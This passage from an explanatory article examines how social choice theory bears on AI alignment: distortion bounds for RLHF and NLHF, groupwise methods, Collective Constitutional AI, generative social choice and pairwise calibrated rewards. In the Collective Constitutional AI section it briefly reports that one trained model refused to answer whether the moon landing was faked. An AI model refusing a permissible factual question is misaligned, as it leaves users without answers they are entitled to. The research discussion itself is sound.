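More comparisons of this kind don't help. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the bound holds even if the developer chooses each pair based on all earlier answers, because every answer is still equally likely to go either way.

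If each user makes two or more comparisons, the lower bound no longer covers every method, but it still covers any that gives a *Condorcet loser* a probability of at most 1/m. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to every other by majority. Raising the majority's utility slightly above 0.1 turns response a into a Condorcet loser, although it still has the highest average utility. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries meet the 1/m condition, so the bound applies to RLHF and NLHF however many comparisons each user makes.

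The ratio makes the loss look worse than it is in absolute terms. For β = 5, the average utilities of a and the other responses in examples of this kind differ by at most about 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1, and this difference shrinks toward zero as the ratio approaches 2.53.

### The guarantee for NLHF

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model against versions of itself to find a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. Such a policy exists because both sides have the same options, so neither can guarantee itself an advantage.

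For a single prompt without the closeness requirement, NLHF produces a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other by majority, NLHF always gives that response. In the earlier example with three descriptions of Paris, it would choose A, while the fitted reward favored B because the data included a worse copy of B. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies never affect a maximal lottery in this way, but near copies can.

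The guarantee for average utility follows from bounding the S-shaped curve by straight lines. Let s = σ(β) − 1/2. This is how far above 50% a user's probability of choosing the better alternative is when her utilities for the two alternatives are 1 and 0. For β = 5, s is about 0.493.

- If x is better than y by d, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the probability of picking x is at most 1/2 + (β/4) × d.
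- If x is worse than y by d, the curve lies below the straight line between its values at −1 and 0, so the probability is at most 1/2 − s × d.

Since s is never more than β/4, both cases give

probability of picking x − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × u(x) − s × u(y).

Now draw x from the NLHF policy and y from the best allowed policy, and average over all users and draws. The left side can't be negative, because no allowed policy beats the NLHF policy. If W stands for average utility, then

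0 ≤ (β/4) × W(NLHF) − s × W(best).

The distortion is therefore at most

β/(4s) = (β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

This equals the lower bound from the coin-toss example, so no other method that uses one comparison per user can have a better general guarantee.

Gölz and colleagues measure closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average of ln(π(x)/ref(x)) over responses x drawn from the trained policy, where π(x) and ref(x) are the probabilities of x under the trained and reference policies. If the reference model gives each of two responses half the time, a policy that always gives one of them has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. A policy that always gives a response the reference model produces once in a million times has a divergence of 13.8. The proof also works for other measures, as long as any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed.

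Training usually penalizes divergence from the reference policy instead of limiting it. The guarantee then compares the trained policy only with policies that are no further from the reference than it is. A policy that never moved from the reference would therefore have a perfect distortion of 1, so the guarantee can't show whether the penalty was too strong.

### How much worse can RLHF be?

Without the closeness requirement, RLHF always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, which is the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of NLHF's factor, so at most of order β². The upper bound is squared because the Borda rule compares the winner with the best response only by how each does against the responses in the data, so the proof uses the straight-line bound twice.

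| β | NLHF | RLHF, lower bound | RLHF, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The same results apply to *direct preference optimization*, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In this analysis it produces the same policy as RLHF.

These results also apply to rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices. Gölz and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the top-ranked model could be about β times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. They don't estimate how far the actual ranking is from a ranking by average usefulness.

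RLHF can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. The table adapts an example from Gölz and colleagues to β = 10.

| Users | Utility for a | Utility for b | Utility for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 in 2,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |

Response a has 200 times the average utility of b. But suppose nearly all comparisons involve c, which almost always wins, and a and b are hardly ever compared directly. Out of 10,000 comparisons with c, b wins about 5.5, mostly because a few users love it, and a wins about 3.7. Training on these comparisons therefore gives b a higher reward than a.

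This would do no harm if the model could give c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference model gives a and b equally often and almost never gives c. The closeness requirement then leaves only a and b to choose from. RLHF chooses b, which has a distortion of about 200. NLHF chooses a, which wins 73% of direct comparisons with b.

Gölz and colleagues use examples like this to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. But the mismatch between the data and the reference model has to be extreme. For β = 10, c's starting probability in their proof is below 10^(−19,000).

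Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. They study a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the fitted rewards can be. In a representative case, its distortion is of order β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. If the frequency and probability never differ by more than a factor of 20, B is about 3. When the responses in the data come from the reference model, the distortion is of order β, as it is for NLHF.

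This result greatly weakens the case against RLHF. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually fail just because users differ. It also gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, rather than reuse comparisons of another model's responses.

RLHF's distortion also depends on how the developer pairs responses. If she draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, every response is compared with the same mix of others. Otherwise, one response may be compared mainly with strong responses and another mainly with weak ones. She then has to infer which of the two is better from comparisons with different responses, which works if all users have the same utilities but can fail if they don't. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can be unbounded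 for any β if the pairs aren't drawn independently. Chatbot Arena doesn't pair models independently, since it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

NLHF's guarantee holds no matter how the developer pairs the responses, because NLHF uses the result for each pair separately. But this requires data on every pair, and 100 responses form 4,950 pairs.

### The same guarantee for overlapping groups

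A policy with high average utility can still serve some groups badly. Services with user accounts often have information about each user, such as settings or custom instructions, and can give different users different responses. Brodkey and colleagues use this to extend the guarantee from the whole population to many groups at once.

If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF separately for each one. But the same user may be a parent, a coffee expert and over 50. With ten groups, treating every combination as its own group would split the data among as many as 1,024 combinations.

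Brodkey and colleagues' method, *groupwise learning from human feedback* (GLHF), instead keeps a lottery over responses and a weight for each group. It gives each user a mixture of the lotteries of all her groups, weighted by the groups' weights. Her single comparison updates the lottery and weight of each of those groups. A group's weight rises when its lottery seems to do better than the mixture. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

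With enough data, no fixed lottery has a noticeable advantage over this policy among the members of any group. The proof for NLHF then applies within each group, so the same factor, such as 2.53 for β = 5, holds for every group relative to that group's best fixed lottery. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population.

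A policy that depends on group membership can have a distortion below 1. If half the users value only a and the other half value only b, any fixed lottery gives an average utility of 1/2. A policy that gives each half its favorite has an average utility of 1, so its distortion for the whole population is 1/2. But if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, no method can improve on NLHF's factor.

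The guarantee is much better for groups whose members mostly agree. Let R be the average utility members would get from their own favorites minus the average utility they get from the best fixed lottery for the group. With enough data, the loss compared with that lottery is at most R × (the factor − 1). If β is 5, the favorites are worth 0.80 on average and the best lottery is worth 0.75, the loss is at most 0.05 × 1.53 ≈ 0.08, so the distortion is at most 1.11 instead of 2.53. The same formula applies to ordinary NLHF if we treat all users as one group, so its worst case isn't a concern for prompts on which nearly everyone agrees.

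Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured the results on other people's ratings. Of the six overlapping groups, one was everyone and the others were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In another test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group, averaged over many runs.

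| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone as one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, without training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, the worst-off group did better with a random choice than with NLHF. Training on the whole population raised average utility but lowered it for several groups. GLHF improved only slightly on the random choice, so most of its advantage over NLHF came from avoiding this harm. The random choice did much worse on the other test, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

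In these tests, the simulated choices followed the ratings exactly, apart from ties. This corresponds to an infinite β, where the theoretical bound is also infinite, so the bound doesn't explain the good results. With β = 4, the coffee figures were similar, at 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF. The researchers call both studies exploratory. They chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, and choosing among four coffees is a far simpler task than training a language model.

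### What a second comparison can reveal

If everyone is indifferent between a and b, a wins half the time. The same is true if half of users strongly prefer a and half strongly prefer b, so one comparison per user can't distinguish the two populations. Asking each user about a second, similar pair would, because users with strong preferences would nearly always give the same answer again, and indifferent users would do so only half the time.

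The same idea helps in the coin-toss example, where 20% of users love a and the rest slightly prefer the other responses. If each user compares a with two different responses, and her two choices are independent given her utilities, she makes the same choice, for or against a, 62% of the time, compared with 50% for comparisons that don't involve a. The developer can conclude that users disagree about a.

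She still can't tell whether a is the best response or the worst. Consider the reverse population, in which 20% of users value a at 0 and everything else at 1, while 80% value a at 0.1 and everything else at 0. Two comparisons per user produce the same data as in the original population, but now a has the lowest average utility. A third comparison per user would tell her which population she has. In the original population, 24% of users pick a all three times and 19% never pick it, while in the reverse population these shares are swapped.

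Under stronger assumptions, one or two comparisons per user can be enough. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), Ge, Halpern and colleagues assume that each response has known features and that a user's utility is a weighted sum of them. Each user's weights form a vector of length 1, so users differ in what they care about but not in how much they care overall. This plays a similar role to the unit-sum assumption for rankings. One comparison per user is then enough to identify the average weights, and therefore the response with the highest average utility, while two are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights.

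The whole distribution matters if the developer aims for something other than average utility. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities, is higher for the first response because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Developers could also get more information without asking for another comparison. Halpern and colleagues mention research in which annotators pick the best of three responses, and other work that measures how long they take to decide, which can indicate how strongly they feel.

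### What the guarantees assume

All the guarantees for average utility assume that inconsistent choices are a sign of weak preferences. But an annotator may also choose inconsistently because she is tired or the responses are long and technical. Since β is the same for everyone, the model would treat her as caring less than a more careful annotator with the same preferences. Using the same β for everyone is another way of putting people's utilities on a common scale, and it is just as debatable as the unit-sum assumption. If people instead make the same choice every time, however slight their preference, the bound is infinite.

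The developer doesn't need to know β to use NLHF, but without it she can't say how large the distortion might be.

The analysis treats each prompt separately and assumes that the trained model can learn any mixture of the listed responses. It therefore leaves out generalization, which can make reward models reverse even unanimous preferences. NLHF also has to predict people's choices between responses that nobody has compared, and the bound doesn't include errors in those predictions. The best policy in the calculation can use only listed responses, so even with a distortion of 1, users get poor answers if every listed response is poor.

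## How are sets of principles, statements or models chosen to represent many people?

RLHF and NLHF both produce a single policy. Other projects choose a set, such as the principles that guide a language model, a few statements that summarize public opinion, or several models for different users. Each of these sets is a committee, like the coworkers' restaurants. The three main projects of this kind are Collective Constitutional AI, generative social choice and pairwise calibrated rewards. They pursue aims other than low distortion or regret, and none of them guarantees either.

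### Models that vote in people's place

Earlier projects used voting to make one decision at a time. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. About 1.3 million people had made more than 18 million choices between two outcomes. The method learns a model of each voter's preferences and combines these models into a single summary. In a new dilemma, the summary predicts how the voters would rank the possible outcomes, and a voting rule picks one outcome.

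Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the voters' models are combined into a summary that gives each outcome one typical utility plus random variation. The outcome with the highest typical utility then wins, or at least ties, under plurality, Borda, Copeland and any other monotonic rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike. But the rules agree because of the summary. On the eleven ballots from the start, plurality selects a and Borda selects b, so no summary of this kind can reproduce those ballots. Combining the voters' models settles much of their disagreement before the vote.

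In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) kept people's models separate. They worked with a service that transports donated food and must decide which organization receives each donation. Participants built models of their own views, and these models voted on their behalf. In a lecture, Procaccia (2026) lists the participants as three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers. The published summary of *WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs.

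### Principles chosen by public vote

*Constitutional AI*, a training method from Anthropic, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. A language model compares responses by following instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and the developers train on its choices. Usually the developers also write the constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write one instead:

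1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. On the online platform Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes in total.
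3. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and incomprehensible statements, which left 275.
4. They gave each statement a score and kept those with the highest scores.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a language model.

The score in the fourth step is called *group-aware consensus*. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, with about 65% in one and 35% in the other. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second group that does. If 86% of each group agree, the score is 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 60% of the smaller group do, overall support is still about 86%, but the score is only 0.60.

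The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the threshold at 0.723, so the first of these two statements would pass and the second would fail. Neither share can exceed 1, so a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group. That is stricter than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

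This selection rule resembles additive utility because it scores each statement separately and takes the highest scores, but it multiplies the groups' support instead of adding up all the votes. This protects the smaller group from principles it dislikes, but doesn't guarantee it any principle of its own, however long the constitution is. A best-representative rule would look for statements that please people whom the other statements leave out, and could include two that contradict each other. It would be a poor way to write a constitution, because every principle can affect every user, whichever one that user prefers.

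The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 86% support in every group scores 0.74 with two groups and 0.55 with four, even if no votes change.

### What changed in the trained model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

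| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use the Elo scale from chess, where a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper's abstract calls the two models equivalent on these ratings, but the difference in harmlessness was just large enough to be statistically significant.

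The clearest benefit was that the public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a social bias test, including disability. It was also more likely to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with its principles about impartiality.

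These differences fit the public constitution, but they don't show how closely the model follows it. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how far such models follow specific principles. The process also gave the model no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

### A short list of statements

A summary of public opinion, unlike a constitution, can include statements that contradict each other. If people write freely about abortion, a good summary has a statement for each common view. The alternatives are all the statements anyone could write, which are too many to list on a ballot.

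Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model for two tasks. It predicts how well a statement would capture a participant's view, based on what she wrote, and it writes new statements that a given group would rate highly. An algorithm uses these abilities to choose k statements for n participants:

1. Judge each possible statement by the n/k remaining participants who like it best, using the lowest rating among them. Choose the statement for which this lowest rating is highest.
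2. Add that statement to the list, assign it to those n/k participants and set them aside.
3. Repeat until everyone has a statement.

With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. Monroe's rule also assigns voters to representatives in groups of equal size. Each participant's utility comes from a single statement, as with best-representative utility, but a large group gets several statements, so a small group cannot take up most of the list.

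Fish and colleagues call their guarantee *balanced justified representation*. It means that no group of n/k or more people would all rate some statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below that level.

To see why, suppose the guarantee fails for 20 of the 100 participants. They would all rate some other statement at 5 or higher, but they all rate the one they were assigned below 5. When the algorithm first assigned a statement to one of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have assigned them all the other statement, with a minimum rating of at least 5. The algorithm chose the statement with the highest possible minimum rating, so everyone assigned in that round must rate their statement at 5 or higher. This includes at least one of the 20, which contradicts the assumption.

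A stronger guarantee would rule out any group of this size whose members all prefer some other statement to their own, but Fish and colleagues show that this guarantee can be impossible to meet.

The algorithm's guarantee doesn't limit how much total utility can be lost. Suppose a list has room for only one statement, and 100 people rate each candidate from 0 to 6. The first statement gets a 6 from 99 people and a 0 from the other person, while the second gets a 1 from everyone. The algorithm chooses the second because its lowest rating is higher, although its ratings add up to 100, compared with 594 for the first.

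The method is also limited by how much text a language model can read at once. In the worst case, an algorithm that shows the model at most an eighth of the participants at a time needs exponentially many attempts. Real opinions are probably more orderly. If they have enough structure, Fish and colleagues prove that the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the number of participants. In their proof, the required sample size grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the list's length.

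### The pilot on abortion

A later version of the paper reports an August 2024 pilot in which 100 US residents described their views on abortion. They also rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") on how well each captured their view. OpenAI's GPT-4o then predicted ratings that participants had given but it hadn't seen. Its average error was 0.93 points, and when two true ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

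GPT-4o was worse at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a standard clustering method to group people with similar views, and GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group. The algorithm then chose five of these statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

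Another 100 people rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o wrote directly from all the original answers. For each list, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

| Result for the assigned statement | List from the algorithm | List written directly by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Rated "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 people | 78 people |
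| Rated lower than "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 people | 9 people |

The last row counts people who all rated some statement from the other list at or above a certain level and their own statement below that level. Such a group would need 20 members to violate the guarantee, so neither list came close to violating it when judged against the other. The test covers only these ten statements, and someone could still write a better one.

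The algorithm's list did well, but its advantage was small. Five well-written statements may be enough to cover most views on abortion, whatever method is used to select them. The ratings may also be higher than they would be in practice, because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings.

### Statements of different lengths and imperfect predictions

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so a tenth of the participants control a tenth of the words. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, the new method gives the majority view nine tenths of the space, because two statements of equal length would be misleading.

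The follow-up also allows for errors by the language model. Suppose its predicted ratings are off by at most one level, and the statements it writes attract at least 80% as many supporters as the best possible statement would. The guarantee then weakens in two ways. A group needs to be 25% larger before it can have a valid complaint, and its members must all rate their own statements more than two levels below the common threshold. The prediction error counts twice because the predicted rating may be too high for the statement someone gets and too low for the one she would have preferred. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce this two-level margin.

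The researchers tested the method on reviews of medicines and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The average rating was 3.4 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.1 to 3.3 for the best of four simpler methods on each data set. When they checked 100 other statements for each data set, 5% to 19% violated the exact guarantee.

This evidence is weaker than that from the abortion pilot because no participant rated the results. GPT-4o helped choose the statements and also supplied the ratings for the evaluation, although with a different prompt for each task.

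### A few reward models instead of one

A set can also consist of models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward function of RLHF with several weighted ones. The aim is *pairwise calibration*, which means that for any two responses, the total weight of the reward functions that favor the first equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer can then train a separate policy on each reward function.

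If 60% of annotators prefer x to y, a single reward function that ranks x higher implies that 100% do. Its error is 0.4, or 0.16 when squared. Two reward functions can match the split exactly if the one that ranks x higher has a weight of 0.6 and the one that ranks y higher has a weight of 0.4.

The number of reward functions doesn't have to grow with the number of annotators. If we draw k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on any pair is at most 1/(4k), as in an opinion poll with k respondents. Some set of k reward functions must therefore do at least this well on average over all pairs. For k = 25, the average squared error of such a set is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points or less.

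The developer doesn't know the annotators' reward functions, however, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for one prompt. Halpern and colleagues instead fit one reward model to the annotators' vote shares, add another fitted to the remaining error, adjust all the weights and repeat. On four data sets, two to four reward models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single reward function could, and the improvement leveled off at around six.

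### Which user gets which model?

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use the resulting policies, which correspond to different definitions of utility for a committee.

| How the developer uses the models | What a user gains | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Show the user an answer from every model | her favorite answer, if she needs only one | best-representative |
| Match each user to the model that suits her | the value of that model | best-representative |
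| Draw a model at random for each request | the average value of the models | additive, divided by k if the weights are equal |

If each user gets the model that suits her best, choosing which k models to offer is the problem that Caragiannis and colleagues studied. Suppose the alternatives in the earlier ten-voter example are four trained models, and the developer can run only two. The regret-minimizing rule would select a and c, and each user would lose at most 0.2. To use the rule, the developer would need people to rank whole models, but most training data compares single responses.

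Pairwise calibration doesn't provide a similar guarantee. Suppose half of the users rank four responses a, b, c, d and the other half rank them d, c, b, a, so users split evenly on every pair. Two equally weighted reward functions that rank the responses b, a, d, c and c, d, a, b also split evenly on every pair, so they are perfectly calibrated. But if each reward function's policy always gives the highest-reward response, the two policies give b and c. If users care only about their first choices, these policies give no one any utility, while a pair of policies that give a and d would provide every user's first choice, so the distortion is infinite.

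This happens because comparisons of two responses don't show which views occur together in one person. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't ensure that the right share of reward functions ranks each response first in a larger set. They suggest that asking people for rankings, or for their favorite of several responses, could provide the missing information.

The best-representative objective also assumes that users end up with the model that suits them best. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) studies users who choose among several platforms partly by quality and partly by habit or brand loyalty. A better model elsewhere doesn't help someone who always stays with a familiar provider.

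Instead of choosing a committee, a developer could go further and train one policy per user, as *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) proposes. The paper also assumes that users have latent utilities and aims to raise their average satisfaction, using a separate reward model for each user's feedback.

Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set partly because extreme personalization could reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that a single policy may be better when a broadly accepted idea of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. This seems right for medical facts, but it is a weak reason to use a single policy for matters of taste, such as the style of a poem.

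### Are preferences a good stand-in for values?

All of these projects start from what people prefer or approve. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor substitute for values. A choice between two answers leaves out most of what a person means by a value such as kindness, and she may hold values that she can't compare on a single scale. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards.

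This objection is more fundamental for implicit utilitarian voting than doubts about unit-sum utilities. Distortion allows for any utilities that fit a voter's ranking, but it assumes that she has some. Someone choosing between an honest answer and a kind one may pick the honest one without having a number in mind for either.

Preferences can also be unjust. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that a car that follows the Moral Machine votes could reproduce the voters' biases. The designers, not the voters, also make an ethical choice when they leave race and ethnicity out of the dilemmas. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) asks how anyone could know that the winning decision is moral. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of students to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may even hold back progress toward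 social justice.

Noothigattu and colleagues answer that ethicists have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, so a machine needs an approximation that society can accept. They would use the vote only when neither the law nor any technical way of avoiding the dilemma resolves it. They also cite an argument by Conitzer and coauthors that combining many people's moral views can cancel out individual mistakes. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for a prejudice that most voters share.

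Another reply is to let people vote on standards instead of single decisions, as participants in Collective Constitutional AI did. This comes closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, and their own proposal would still need some way to settle disagreements that remain after negotiation. But voting on short statements involves little negotiation. Although participants could add their own statements, the process didn't ask them to give reasons or work out compromises between conflicting principles.

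Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, defend social choice theory as a way to analyze collective decisions, but they don't reduce democracy to adding up preferences. They argue that the public should have a say throughout development, including in the choice of training data and objectives. The first decision they list is whether to build the system at all, which a vote on how a chatbot should behave comes too late to settle.
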